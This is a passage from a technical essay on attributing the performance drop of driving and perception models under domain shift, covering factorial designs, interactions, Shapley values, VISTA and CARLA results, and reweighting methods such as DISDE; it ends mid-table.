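In another comparison, the policy learned from 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes with human driving, then practised on the Singapore map, and did only modestly better than NOMAD. This suggests that, for these two scores, most of what a model needs from the new city is in its map, and local driving behaviour adds less.

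The types of failure also point to layout, more clearly from Boston to Singapore than from Singapore to Boston. In the first direction, failures that involve leaving the road fall from 36.0% to 0.9% of cases, which accounts for 70% of the total improvement. In the second, they fall from 26.9% to 2.4%, which accounts for about half. Most of the rest comes from cars that previously stayed on the road and avoided collisions but ran out of time.

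The side of the road that traffic drives on explains little of the loss. Mirroring Singapore's map so that traffic keeps right raises the unadapted Boston policy's success from 42.3% to 44.0%, which recovers 13% of the mismatch loss. Mirroring Boston's map for the Singapore policy recovers 8%. Realism falls slightly in both cases. NOMAD also brings similar gains in the transfer from Boston to Pittsburgh, even though traffic keeps right in both cities.

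The case against behaviour as a major cause is weaker. From Boston to Singapore, the part of the realism score that covers the road rises from about 0.55 to above 0.87, while the part that covers speed and acceleration falls from about 0.51 to 0.42. The overall score improves because the cars stay on the road, even though their movements become less human. The score does not directly measure horn use or courtesy gestures. NOMAD also received some information about local behaviour, because its traffic densities and approximate speed limits came from recorded Singapore traffic.

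NOMAD and the bent roads also measure different effects of layout. Bahari and colleagues change the road but leave the past track almost unchanged, so they measure how well a model uses the map before drivers have reacted to the new road. In NOMAD's simulator, every car responds to the new road and to the other cars, so the effect of the map includes the changes in behaviour it causes. But these drivers are simulated, and only recordings from the new city can show whether people there drive the same way.

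## Measuring interactions and dividing the drop among factors

A tester who has measured each factor separately still has to find out whether the losses add up. If they don't, the difference is the interaction. For two factors *a* and *b*, with *v* again standing for a fixed model's score,

interaction = joint loss − loss from *a* alone − loss from *b* alone
= *v*(*a* alone) + *v*(*b* alone) − *v*(none) − *v*(*a* and *b*)

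An interaction is positive when the factors together lower performance by more than the sum of their separate drops, and negative when they lower it by less.

The formula needs four scores, and adding one factor at a time to the source gives only three. For the invented camera detector that scored 70 at home, 60 at night and 55 with lower cameras, a joint score of 30 gave an interaction of 15 points. A joint score of 55 would make the interaction −10, but the one-factor scores would be the same. Running the one-factor tests for longer doesn't help, because none of them combines night with lower cameras.

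### Choosing which combinations to run

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors. With *n* factors that each take two values, this requires 2ⁿ conditions, which is 4 for two factors, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. *AutoCF* (2026), a system for simulating floods, runs all eight combinations of three flood drivers.

Five factors give 32 conditions, which take 3,200 simulated drives at 100 drives per condition. Measuring the mismatch losses as well requires training a model for each condition, which adds 128 days of training at four days per model.

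A partial factorial design tests a chosen subset of the combinations. For five two-valued factors, the 16 combinations in which an even number of factors have changed are enough to estimate all five single effects and all ten pairwise interactions. Interactions among three or more factors must be negligible, or they will distort these estimates. With three factors, testing half of the combinations can't separate a factor's own effect from the interaction of the other two.

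A smaller check compares each factor's effect when added to the source with its effect when removed from the target. This takes 2*n* + 2 conditions, or 12 for five factors. It can show that a factor interacts with other factors, but not which ones.

### Five factors in the VISTA simulator

The broadest test of combined factors in driving is Mallak and Maalouf's *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, which uses a simulator called VISTA. VISTA works from recordings of real drives (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *VISTA 2.0*). It finds the recorded frame closest to the simulated car's position, projects it into 3D and renders it from the car's viewpoint.

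The five factors are scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). Most of the models learned to drive among cars on rural roads on dry summer days. Mallak and Maalouf changed up to three factors at once and ran 100 episodes per condition, each of at most 200 steps, or just under seven seconds. The table shows average losses relative to each model's score in its training condition.

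| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to fall | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain and cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81.0% |

Moving to urban roads at night costs less on average than either change alone, although the separate losses add up to 62%.

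The averages don't show how much the models differed. A small vision transformer trained from scratch fell from 100 to 63.3 with one change, 56.3 with two and 49.4 with three. A policy using image features from BLIP-2, a large model pretrained on pictures and text, scored 89.0 with one change, 87.6 with two and 89.8 with three.

The slight rise at three changes, which Mallak and Maalouf take as a sign of interactions, could come entirely from which conditions they tested. The three averages cover different sets of five, seven and three conditions. The set of five includes urban driving on a dry day, which has the lowest score of all at 60.6, and the set of three includes winter snow with animals, at 98.7. Finding an interaction requires matched conditions.

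### Urban roads at night

The BLIP-2 policy has scores for all four combinations of scene and time, with season, weather and road users held fixed.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100.0 | 92.1 |
| Urban | 60.6 | 84.8 |

Urban roads alone lower the score by 39.4 points, and night alone lowers it by 7.9. If these losses were additive, the policy would score 52.7 on urban roads at night. It scores 84.8, so the joint loss is 15.2 points and the interaction is −32.1.

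The size of each factor's effect now depends on which change comes first.

| Order of changes | Loss from urban | Loss from night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban first, then night | 39.4 | −24.2 | 15.2 |
| Night first, then urban | 7.3 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| Average | 23.35 | −8.15 | 15.2 |

The bottom row contains the Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Zhang and colleagues use the rule to divide a change in a model's performance. With *n* factors, the value for factor *j* is

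φ*ⱼ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* and *j*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other factors and |*S*| is the number of factors in it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* change before *j*. The values always add up to the whole drop. With two factors, each one receives its separate loss plus half of the interaction, so here urban receives 39.4 − 16.05 and night receives 7.9 − 16.05.

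Night's Shapley value of −8.15 is the average of two opposite effects. On rural roads the policy scores 7.9 points lower at night than by day, while on urban roads it scores 24.2 points higher. The average doesn't show that darkness helps this policy in general, so it should appear alongside the four scores and not replace them.

### Adding a third factor

The same policy also has scores with animals in place of cars, which completes a full design with three factors.

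| Road users | Rural day | Rural night | Urban day | Urban night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100.0 | 92.1 | 60.6 | 84.8 |
| Animals | 97.3 | 86.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 |

With animals, the interaction between urban roads and night is −33.5 points, almost the same as with cars.

The three factors can now be added in six orders. Urban roads add 39.4 points to the drop if they come first, 7.3 after night alone, 33.7 after animals alone and 0.2 after both. The first and last cases each occur in two of the six orders and the middle two in one each, so the Shapley value for urban roads is 20.0. The values for night and animals are −7.0 and 1.0, and all three add up to the total drop of 14.0 points.

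These scores also show how a partial design can make an interaction look like the effect of a single factor. Suppose a tester runs only the four conditions with an even number of changes: the baseline, urban night with cars, urban day with animals and rural night with animals. The two conditions with cars average 92.4 and the two with animals average 74.9, so animals seem to lower the score by 17.5 points. Across all eight conditions, they lower it by 1.1. The other 16.4 points come from the interaction between urban roads and night, which these four conditions can't separate from the effect of animals.

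Zhang and colleagues calculate exact Shapley values only for small numbers of factors and use approximations for larger ones. One approximation averages over a random sample of orders. With ten factors, sampling twenty orders requires at most 182 conditions instead of 1,024.

### The sampling error

Scores from 100 episodes are imprecise, and an interaction combines the errors of four scores. If each episode either succeeds or fails, the standard error of a success rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). This gives 4.9 points for urban day, 2.7 for rural night and 3.6 for urban night. It gives zero for the perfect rural score, which is too low, because a policy that succeeds 97% of the time would still complete all 100 episodes about 5% of the time.

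If the scores are independent, the standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 6.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about −45 to −19, so chance variation between episodes is very unlikely to explain the interaction. Each Shapley value has half that standard error, 3.3 points, which gives 95% intervals of 17 to 30 for urban roads and −15 to −2 for night.

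A score of 60.6 can't be a count of successes in 100 episodes. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023) ran similar tests in VISTA and scored the average share of each episode that the car drove without failing. If 60.6 was scored the same way, the errors above would be upper limits, because partial credit can only reduce the variation between episodes.

The calculation treats the 100 episodes as independent, but episodes from the same recorded drive probably resemble each other. If the 100 episodes carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the errors would grow by about 40%. The interaction would still be clear, but night's Shapley value would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs.

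### What else changed between conditions

VISTA replays recordings, so a night test usually uses a different drive from a day test, perhaps on another street with other traffic. *Drive Anywhere* bases its simulation on about two hours of real driving, spread over all its scenes, seasons, weather and times of day. A single difficult stretch of road could therefore strongly affect the result for one condition.

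Daytime rain raises the BLIP-2 policy's urban score from 60.6 to 80.7 with cars and from 63.6 to 84.8 with animals, almost as much as night does. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see in the city at night, but that can't explain the improvement in daytime rain. A simpler explanation is that something in the dry daytime city recordings, such as hard shadows or a difficult street, is especially hard for a policy trained on rural roads.

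*See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi et al., 2026) reports results for the same four conditions with 13 policies. The interaction is negative for every policy, from −13 to −60 points, so it is not a quirk of one policy. But if the tests replay the same recordings, a peculiarity of those recordings could affect all 13 results. The three altered conditions also use types of car that were not in training, while the baseline uses familiar ones.

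The policy's problem in the city seems to be mostly unfamiliarity. Mallak and Maalouf also trained the BLIP-2 policy on a mixture of rural day, rural night and dry urban day data. With animals on the road, its urban day score rose from 63.6 to 87.5, and the interaction shrank from −33.5 to −10.5. To separate the effect of night from that of the street, a tester would need recordings of the same urban streets by day and by night.

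The coverage of conditions is also uneven. The listed values of the five factors allow 96 combinations, though some, such as snow in summer, are unrealistic. The results for the BLIP-2 policy cover 16 of them. The partial design for five two-valued factors requires the same number, but these 16 don't follow its pattern. Winter appears only with snow, so their effects can't be separated, and night appears only in dry summer conditions.

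Rain appears only on urban roads, so it is never the only change for a policy trained on rural roads. The only score for rain as a single change is 93.1, from the policy trained on three environments. That is 6.9 points below 100, which matches the reported average loss for rain, so the average appears to come from that one score. The 31% loss for night includes much weaker models, so the two losses cover different sets of models.

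The training sets also differ in size. Mallak and Maalouf report that going from 5 to 14 recorded drives improves the small vision transformer by 11.8 points, from 45.4 to 57.2. But the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. A version trained on 5 summer drives scored 52.4, so the change of season accounts for 7.0 points and the extra drives, which also came with more validation data, for 4.8. This division depends on changing the season before adding drives. Calculating it in the other order requires a score for 14 spring drives, which is missing.

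The claim that season and night compound each other has a similar weakness. Models trained in spring and tested on summer nights lost 81.0%, well above the 46% obtained by adding the seasonal loss of 15.2% to the night loss of 31.0%. But the seasonal figure comes from models trained in summer and tested in spring. A fair test requires the spring-trained model's score on summer days.

For time of day, too, the drop depends on the direction of the shift. It is 31.0% on average from day to night and 67.4% from night to day. Night is probably the harder condition, which alone should make the night-to-day drop smaller. The larger drop must therefore come from mismatch between the two conditions, which a small set of night recordings could make worse. The single training environments that Mallak and Maalouf describe are all daytime ones, so it is unclear which model the 67.4% drop belongs to.

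### CARLA's towns and weather

An older test shows the opposite kind of interaction. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the simulator, tested three driving systems in a familiar town and a new one, each in familiar and new weather. The first system was a modular pipeline with separate stages for perception, planning and control. The second learned by imitating human drivers, and the third by reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving during trial and error. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the car reached its goal in time on roads without traffic.

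| Task | System | Both familiar | New town | New weather | Both new | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Pipeline | 98 | 92 | 100 | 50 | 44 |
| Straight road | Imitation | 95 | 97 | 98 | 80 | 20 |
| Straight road | Reinforcement | 89 | 74 | 86 | 68 | 3 |
| One turn | Pipeline | 82 | 61 | 95 | 50 | 24 |
| One turn | Imitation | 89 | 59 | 90 | 48 | 12 |
| One turn | Reinforcement | 34 | 12 | 16 | 20 | −26 |
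| Longer route | Pipeline | 80 | 24 | 94 | 47 | −9 |
| Longer route | Imitation | 86 | 40 | 84 | 44 | −6 |
| Longer route | Reinforcement | 14 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −15 |

On a straight road, the new town alone lowers the pipeline's score of 98 by 6 points, and the new weather alone raises it by 2. If these effects simply added up, the pipeline would score 94 with both changes, but it scores 50. The Shapley values assign 28 points of the drop to the town and 20 to the weather, so the weather receives over two fifths of the drop even though it looks harmless alone.

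Dosovitskiy and colleagues trace the collapse to the perception stage, which fails systematically in complex weather in the new town. The planner then has no usable road to follow, so the system either works well or fails completely. The new weather has two conditions, cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset. A pipeline that worked in one and failed in the other would score about 50 on every task, close to the 50, 50 and 47 in the table. The "new weather" scores may therefore average a harmless change and a very harmful one.

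They attribute the mild effect of weather alone to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. A factor's measured effect depends on how much that factor varied in training.

The paper reports 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and set of weather conditions. If each score came from 25 independent episodes, the standard error would be about 12 points for the interaction of 44 and about 16 for the interaction of −9, so only the first would be clearly different from zero. A score of 98% isn't possible with 25 episodes, so the actual number of episodes was probably higher and the standard errors smaller.

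Changing the town also changes more than one factor. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes the new town as a smaller version of the first with different textures. Straight routes averaged 200 m in the familiar town and 100 m in the new one, and the longer routes averaged 770 m and 360 m. Shorter routes give a car fewer chances to fail, so the table may understate the harm from the new surroundings. The success rate also ignores crashes, and *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* points out that the test therefore mostly measures lane keeping and turning. A system could collide more often in new weather without lowering its success rate.

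### Floors, ceilings and ratios

A score can't fall below zero, and this limit alone can make the interaction negative. The reinforcement learner's success rate on longer routes falls from 14 to 3 in the new town and to 2 in the new weather. These separate losses of 11 and 12 points add up to 23, but the combined loss can't exceed 14, so the interaction would be negative whatever the score was with both changes.

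*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a starker case with robot arms. It tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 1.1% when the camera was moved and to 4.1% when the arm's starting position was changed. Even if both changes together reduced the success rate to zero, the interaction would be −71.3 points. This figure doesn't show how the two changes affect each other inside the model.

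Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, it can hide the effect of individual factors until they combine. Suppose a car normally stays 50 cm from the lane edge, and each of two changes shifts it 30 cm toward that edge. Either change alone leaves the success rate at 100%, but both together put the car over the line every time. The shifts add exactly, yet the success rates show an interaction of 100 points. The CARLA pipeline's scores of 92 and 100, followed by 50, could partly reflect such a threshold.

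Ratios avoid predictions below zero. If two factors cause failures independently, the chance of avoiding both kinds of failure is the product of the separate chances, so it makes sense to multiply success rates. Fei and colleagues use a measure that works this way. For success rates *s*₀₀ with neither change, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ with one change each and *s*₁₁ with both, it simplifies to

(*s*₀₀*s*₁₁ − *s*₁₀*s*₀₁) / (*s*₀₀ + *s*₁₀ + *s*₀₁ + *s*₁₁)²

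This is zero when the joint score equals the product of the two single-change scores divided by the baseline. Its sign convention is the reverse of the one above, so a negative value means the factors compound.

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, compare the joint score with a third baseline, the lower of the two single-change scores. In simulation, the joint score was within 6% of this baseline for 16 of 21 pairs of factors, and they conclude that most pairs do not compound. But if only the worse factor matters, the losses do not add, so the same result is a negative interaction when measured in points.

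The three yardsticks give the following predictions. "From-scratch policy" is the one in *See Less, Drive Better* that uses no pretrained image features.

| Test with two changes | Measured | If losses add | If ratios multiply | If only the worse factor counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 policy, urban night | 84.8 | 52.7 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
| From-scratch policy, urban night | 45 | −15 | 16.5 | 30 |
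| CARLA pipeline, straight road, new town and weather | 50 | 94 | 93.9 | 92 |
| CARLA reinforcement learner, longer route, new town and weather | 6 | −9 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Real robot arm, new table texture and distracting objects | 50.0 | 41.7 | 46.4 | 52.8 |

For the BLIP-2 policy and the pipeline, the measured score is far from all three predictions, so the interaction appears whichever prediction is used. The robot arm's score is above two predictions and below the third, but these differences are within the sampling error of Xie and colleagues' real-robot tests, which had 12 trials per variation.

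The same driving record can show a large or small interaction depending on the units used. In CARLA's task with traffic, the pipeline drove 10.2 km between incursions into the opposite lane under familiar conditions, 16.1 km in new weather, 0.45 km in the new town and 0.40 km with both changes. Adding the two separate changes in distance to the familiar-conditions value predicts 6.35 km for both changes together, about sixteen times the measured value. Converted to incursions per kilometre, the rates are 0.10, 0.06, 2.22 and 2.50. The same calculation with these rates predicts 2.19, 12% below the measured value.

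## Estimating contributions from recorded data alone

Measuring an interaction takes at least four scores, and so far each one has come from a simulation or recording with the right combination of factors. A team that has only a trained model and labelled logs from two places can't run the missing combinations. It can estimate the scores for some of them by reweighting its recordings, if the two sets of logs contain enough similar situations.

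### A different mix or different error rates

The simplest estimate splits the performance drop into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to outcome shift. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Outcome shift, also called concept shift, is a change in how outcomes relate to inputs. Labelling rules can cause it directly. For example, Waymo leaves parked bicycles unlabelled.

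Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the split as

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[*Z*₀] − E₀[*Z*₀]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀]

where ℓ is the model's error on one example, 0 stands for the source and 1 for the target. *Z*₀ and *Z*₁ are the average errors on a given kind of input in each domain. The bracket keeps the source's error rates and changes only the mix of inputs, which gives the effect of covariate shift. The last term keeps the target's mix and changes the error rates, which gives the effect of outcome shift.

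Suppose a camera model moves from a daytime taxi fleet to an overnight delivery fleet.

| | Taxi fleet (source) | Delivery fleet (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of night frames | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate by day | 10% | 15% |
| Error rate at night | 30% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 14% | 35% |

With the taxi fleet's error rates and the delivery fleet's mix, the overall error would be 26%. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 12 of the 21 added percentage points and outcome shift for 9. Changing the error rates first gives 15 and 6 instead, because the two changes interact. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley values, 13.5 and 7.5.

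The team can calculate the 26% without any new driving. They weight each taxi frame by its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source, which is 4 for night frames and 0.25 for day frames, and then average the weighted errors. This method is called reweighting, and the weight is called a density ratio. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In a source set of 1,000 frames, the 200 night frames would carry 80% of the weight, and the estimate would be about as noisy as one from 300 equally weighted frames.

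In this example, "outcome shift" includes the effects of anything the team did not record. The logs record only day and night, so the rise in night errors from 30% to 40% could come from darker streets, a different camera or stricter labels.

### DISDE

If some target inputs hardly ever occur in the source, their source error rate is mostly guesswork. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare error rates only on inputs that are common in both domains. Their method, DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition), defines a shared mix of inputs

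*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

where *p* and *q* are the frequencies of input *x* in the source and target. The drop then has three terms. For the two fleets, the shared mix is half day and half night.

| Term | Formula | Added error in the fleet example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder but familiar cases | E*ₛ*[*Z*₀] − E₀[*Z*₀] | 20 − 14 = 6 | Reweight the existing training data |
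| Changed input-outcome relations | E*ₛ*[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀] | 27.5 − 20 = 7.5 | Label target data or record more inputs |
| Cases rare or unseen in training | E₁[*Z*₁] − E*ₛ*[*Z*₁] | 35 − 27.5 = 7.5 | Collect those cases and retrain |

The rows for familiar and rare cases both measure covariate shift, and Cai and colleagues warn that the division between them can be somewhat arbitrary. The two rows add up to 13.5 points, which matches the Shapley value because the shared mix is exactly halfway between the two fleets. In general, the two methods give different numbers.

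To estimate the terms from real data, the tester trains a classifier to predict which domain each input came from. With equal numbers of examples from both domains, each source example gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example gets the probability that it came from the source. Examples that could have come from either domain therefore count most. These weights can't exceed 1 before rescaling, while a density ratio has no upper limit.

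Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a model that uses census data to predict whether a person has a job. The model scored 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.29 points of the drop to changed relations, 0.78 to harder but familiar cases and 1.35 to rare or unseen ones. The standard error was about 1 point for the largest term and 0.7 for the others.

The team had set up this result by withholding each person's education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. When they added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent change in the relation was thus a difference in a missing input. A driving log that doesn't record street lighting could mislead a tester in the same way.

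Another test used a model trained only on people aged 25 or under and applied to the general population. DISDE correctly assigned 17.21 points to the term for rare or unseen cases and almost nothing to the other two.

The attribution also depends on how the tester represents the inputs. For satellite photographs, Cai and colleagues used the features that each network computes just before its final output. They compared ordinary training with DANN, which trains the network to produce features that look alike in both domains. The table shows how many points of accuracy each term accounts for.

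| Training method | Harder but familiar | Changed relations | Rare or unseen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

Both rows use the same photographs and labels. DANN made the features overlap, but the same features then corresponded to different land uses in the two domains, so most of the drop moved to the term for changed relations. A split based on learned features therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

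DISDE also needs a score that is an average over examples. Average precision doesn't qualify because it is computed from a ranking of all detections together. A driving team could use the share of objects missed, or a planner's error averaged over scenes.

### Using a causal graph

A two-way split can't separate the effect of a narrower street from that of a new lidar. Zhang and colleagues divide the drop further with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. For a lidar detector, a simple graph might run from street width to the distance of nearby cars, then to the number of points each car returns, then to whether the detector finds the car.

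Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given the variables with arrows into it. If the target city has narrower streets, only the mechanism for street width changes, even though distances and point counts change as a result. If the target fleet has a new lidar, only the mechanism for the number of points at a given distance changes. With the right graph, the method could separate these two causes, which a simple comparison of points per car in ONCE and KITTI mixes together.

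To estimate the error when a set *S* of mechanisms has changed, the tester weights each source example by

*w*(*x*) = ∏ *q*(*xⱼ* | parents of *xⱼ*) / *p*(*xⱼ* | parents of *xⱼ*)

where the product runs over the mechanisms in *S* and the parents are the variables with arrows into *xⱼ*. If only the lidar changes, for example, a car 20 m away with 50 points gets a large weight if that count is more common at 20 m in the target. Classifiers trained to tell the domains apart supply the ratios. Shapley values then divide the total change in error among the mechanisms.

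Zhang and colleagues work out a simple case by hand. A model predicts *Y* as φ*X*, but the true slope changes from θ₁ to θ₂ and the mean of *X* from μ₁ to μ₂. With σ² as the variance of *X*, the contributions to the rise in squared error are

from *X*: ½(μ₂² − μ₁²)[(θ₂ − φ)² + (θ₁ − φ)²]

from *Y* given *X*: (σ² + ½μ₁² + ½μ₂²)[(θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²]

Suppose the model has the right slope for the source (φ = θ₁ = 1), the slope changes to 1.5, the mean of *X* moves from 0 to 2, and σ² is 1. The error rises by 1.25, with 0.5 attributed to the shift in *X* and 0.75 to the changed slope. Shifting *X* alone would not raise the error, since the model would still be right everywhere. The shift in *X* still receives 40% of the rise because a wrong slope adds more error at large values of *X*.

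The method assumes that the tester knows the graph and has recorded every variable in it. It also assumes that the mechanisms change independently, and that every value in the target could also have occurred in the source given the same parent values. Like DISDE, it needs an average error over examples. For driving, recording every variable is probably the hardest condition to meet, because logs rarely include the brightness of street lamps or dirt on a lens.

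In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care units in the American Midwest and tested it in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift in age. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced this increase by 36.6%.

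The two percentages are close but measure different things, because extra training data can help in other ways too. The experiment shows that the method can detect a real shift in age, but not that 29.5% is the correct share, since the hospitals also differed in ways the team did not control.

### Looking for the affected subgroup

An average can hide a large loss for a few inputs. Singh and colleagues look for such losses with the Subgroup-scanning Hierarchical Inference Framework for performance drifT (SHIFT), which is unrelated to the synthetic driving dataset of the same name. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with a similar name that explains changes in a model's average prediction, not its accuracy.

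The subgroup method first tests whether covariate or outcome shift has lowered performance by more than a chosen amount in any subgroup above a chosen size. If so, it tests which variables could explain the drop. It does not need a causal graph. In one case, a model that predicts public health insurance coverage lost 13.7% accuracy on average between Nebraska and Louisiana, but 19.4% in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data.

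A hospital example more closely resembles the problem of labelling rules. A model that predicts unplanned readmissions lost 6.1% accuracy when it was used at another hospital. The method identified the number of emergency department visits as a possible explanation for both kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues then found that the two hospitals had extracted that number differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

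People used the statistics to decide where to look, but they found the cause by examining the data pipeline. A flag is also weak evidence by itself, because the method flags a variable whenever a test fails to reject it as an explanation. With little data, the test may fail to reject poor explanations too.

### When the two domains do not overlap

All these methods compare similar inputs across domains, but raw sensor data may not contain similar inputs. A classifier can easily tell a 64-beam scan from a 32-beam scan, even when both were recorded on the same street. It assigns every scan to its own domain with near certainty, so almost all of DISDE's weights fall to zero. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that when two distributions have no values in common, the density ratio is undefined and reweighting is impossible.

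Reweighting can fail even when the distributions partly overlap. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives an example of two round clouds of points in a plane, each with standard deviation 1, whose centres are 3 units apart along both axes. A point at the centre of one cloud is about 8,100 times less likely in the other, and the classifier's estimates of the density ratio are noticeably wrong.

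Small differences add up in the same way, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of 200 independent image features produces the same ratio of 8,100. *Mandoline* (2021) accordingly names complex, high-dimensional data and mismatched ranges of inputs as the two main difficulties for reweighting.

More data from the same two fleets can't fix a complete lack of overlap, because the quantity to be estimated is itself undetermined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, examine the usual measure of outcome shift, which averages the difference between source and target labels over a set of inputs. If a target input never occurs in the source, the source data don't determine its label there, so the measure can take arbitrary values. If labels are 0 or 1 and 30% of target inputs never occur in the source, the measure can vary by 0.3 without contradicting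 any recording.

People could supply the missing labels by annotating target scenes under the source's rules, but that would be a new experiment. Chen and Xia instead pair each source input with nearby target inputs using optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. They define outcome shift as the average difference in labels within these pairs, a quantity that exists even when the source and target inputs do not overlap.

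The target error has an upper limit made up of the source error, a term for the distance between source and target inputs, and a term for the difference in their labels. These terms do not give each shift's actual contribution, because a large term can raise the limit without raising the error. The limit also depends on how distance is measured. For two lidars, the tester would need a measure that treats a sparse scan and a dense scan of similar streets as close.

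### Working with recorded attributes

Two sensor rigs that never produce the same data still record many of the same situations, such as a pedestrian 20 m away at night. Cai and colleagues let the tester replace the raw inputs with recorded attributes of these situations. This makes overlap much easier to achieve, but it moves the sensor's effect into the term for changed relations, along with everything else the attributes leave out. The split can show, for example, how much of a performance drop comes from a different mix of distances, but it can't identify the lidar as the cause of the rest.

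In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating a full density ratio by matching only chosen statistics, such as how often each range of distances occurs. Their method needs no target labels. But they note that without assumptions about what stayed the same, or knowledge of the causes, many different changes could have produced the same target data. They limit the method to meaningful features, like those in a table, and exclude raw images.

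The largest recent driving study based on such attributes is Cao, Jaber and colleagues' *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026). They ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar detector, TransFusion-L, on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. They then trained a model to predict the result from the object's distance, direction, class, size, visibility and number of lidar points. They used Shapley values to find which attribute mattered most to the prediction at each distance.

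| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Most important attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | number of lidar points |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | object class |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | object size |
| over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | distance |

Class makes a large difference. The share of objects that only the camera detector found was 16.8% for traffic cones and 2.9% for trucks. Distance and the number of points also interact, and their interaction affected the prediction more than direction did by itself. A distant object with few points is therefore harder to detect than the two separate effects would suggest.

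These rates can help estimate the effect of covariate shift. The camera detector found 57.5% of objects at 10 to 30 m and 37.9% at 30 to 50 m, while the lidar detector found 69.0% and 57.1%. If the share of objects in the farther band were 10 percentage points higher in a new city, and the share in the nearer band 10 points lower, we would expect the camera detector's overall detection rate to fall by 2.0 points and the lidar detector's by 1.2 points. This assumes the rates within each band stay the same, which may not hold if the new city also has more cones or denser traffic.

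The study tests both detectors on the dataset they were built for, so it doesn't measure a cross-domain drop. Its Shapley values divide a prediction among an object's attributes, whereas those of Zhang and colleagues divide a change in error among changed mechanisms. The study counts missed objects but not false detections. It leaves out light and weather because they vary by scene and so can't explain why the camera detector found one pedestrian in a rainy scene and missed another.

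The rates depend on the detectors as well as the sensors. The share of pedestrians found only by camera was 6.4% with FCOS3D, an older camera detector, and 13.7% with StreamPETR. The ratio between pedestrians and cars was more stable. With all three camera detectors that Cao and colleagues tried, the share for pedestrians was about 2.5 times the share for cars. Pedestrians also had a higher share than cars on KITTI and Waymo.

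Even a stable pattern doesn't establish a cause. A nearby car with few lidar points may be mostly hidden behind a van, which would also block the camera's view. The number of points then predicts failure, but a denser lidar might not help. Deleting beams from the same scans, as Eskandar and colleagues did with KITTI, would test the effect of the points directly, because the car and the van stay where they are.

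## Checking whether different methods agree

Simulators, re-simulation, swaps and recorded data each have their own sources of error, so a finding is more convincing when several methods support it. But the studies have to measure the same thing, and some that seem to contradict each other don't.

### Does a denser lidar help a model trained on a sparse one?

It did in Richter and colleagues' real recordings and in the KITTI scans from which Eskandar and colleagues deleted beams. But CenterPoint did far worse in Fang and colleagues' simulated LiDAR-CS data. The table shows the mAP of their five detectors, trained on 16-beam data and tested on data from four lidars.

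| Detector | 16 beams | 32 beams | 40 beams | 64 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
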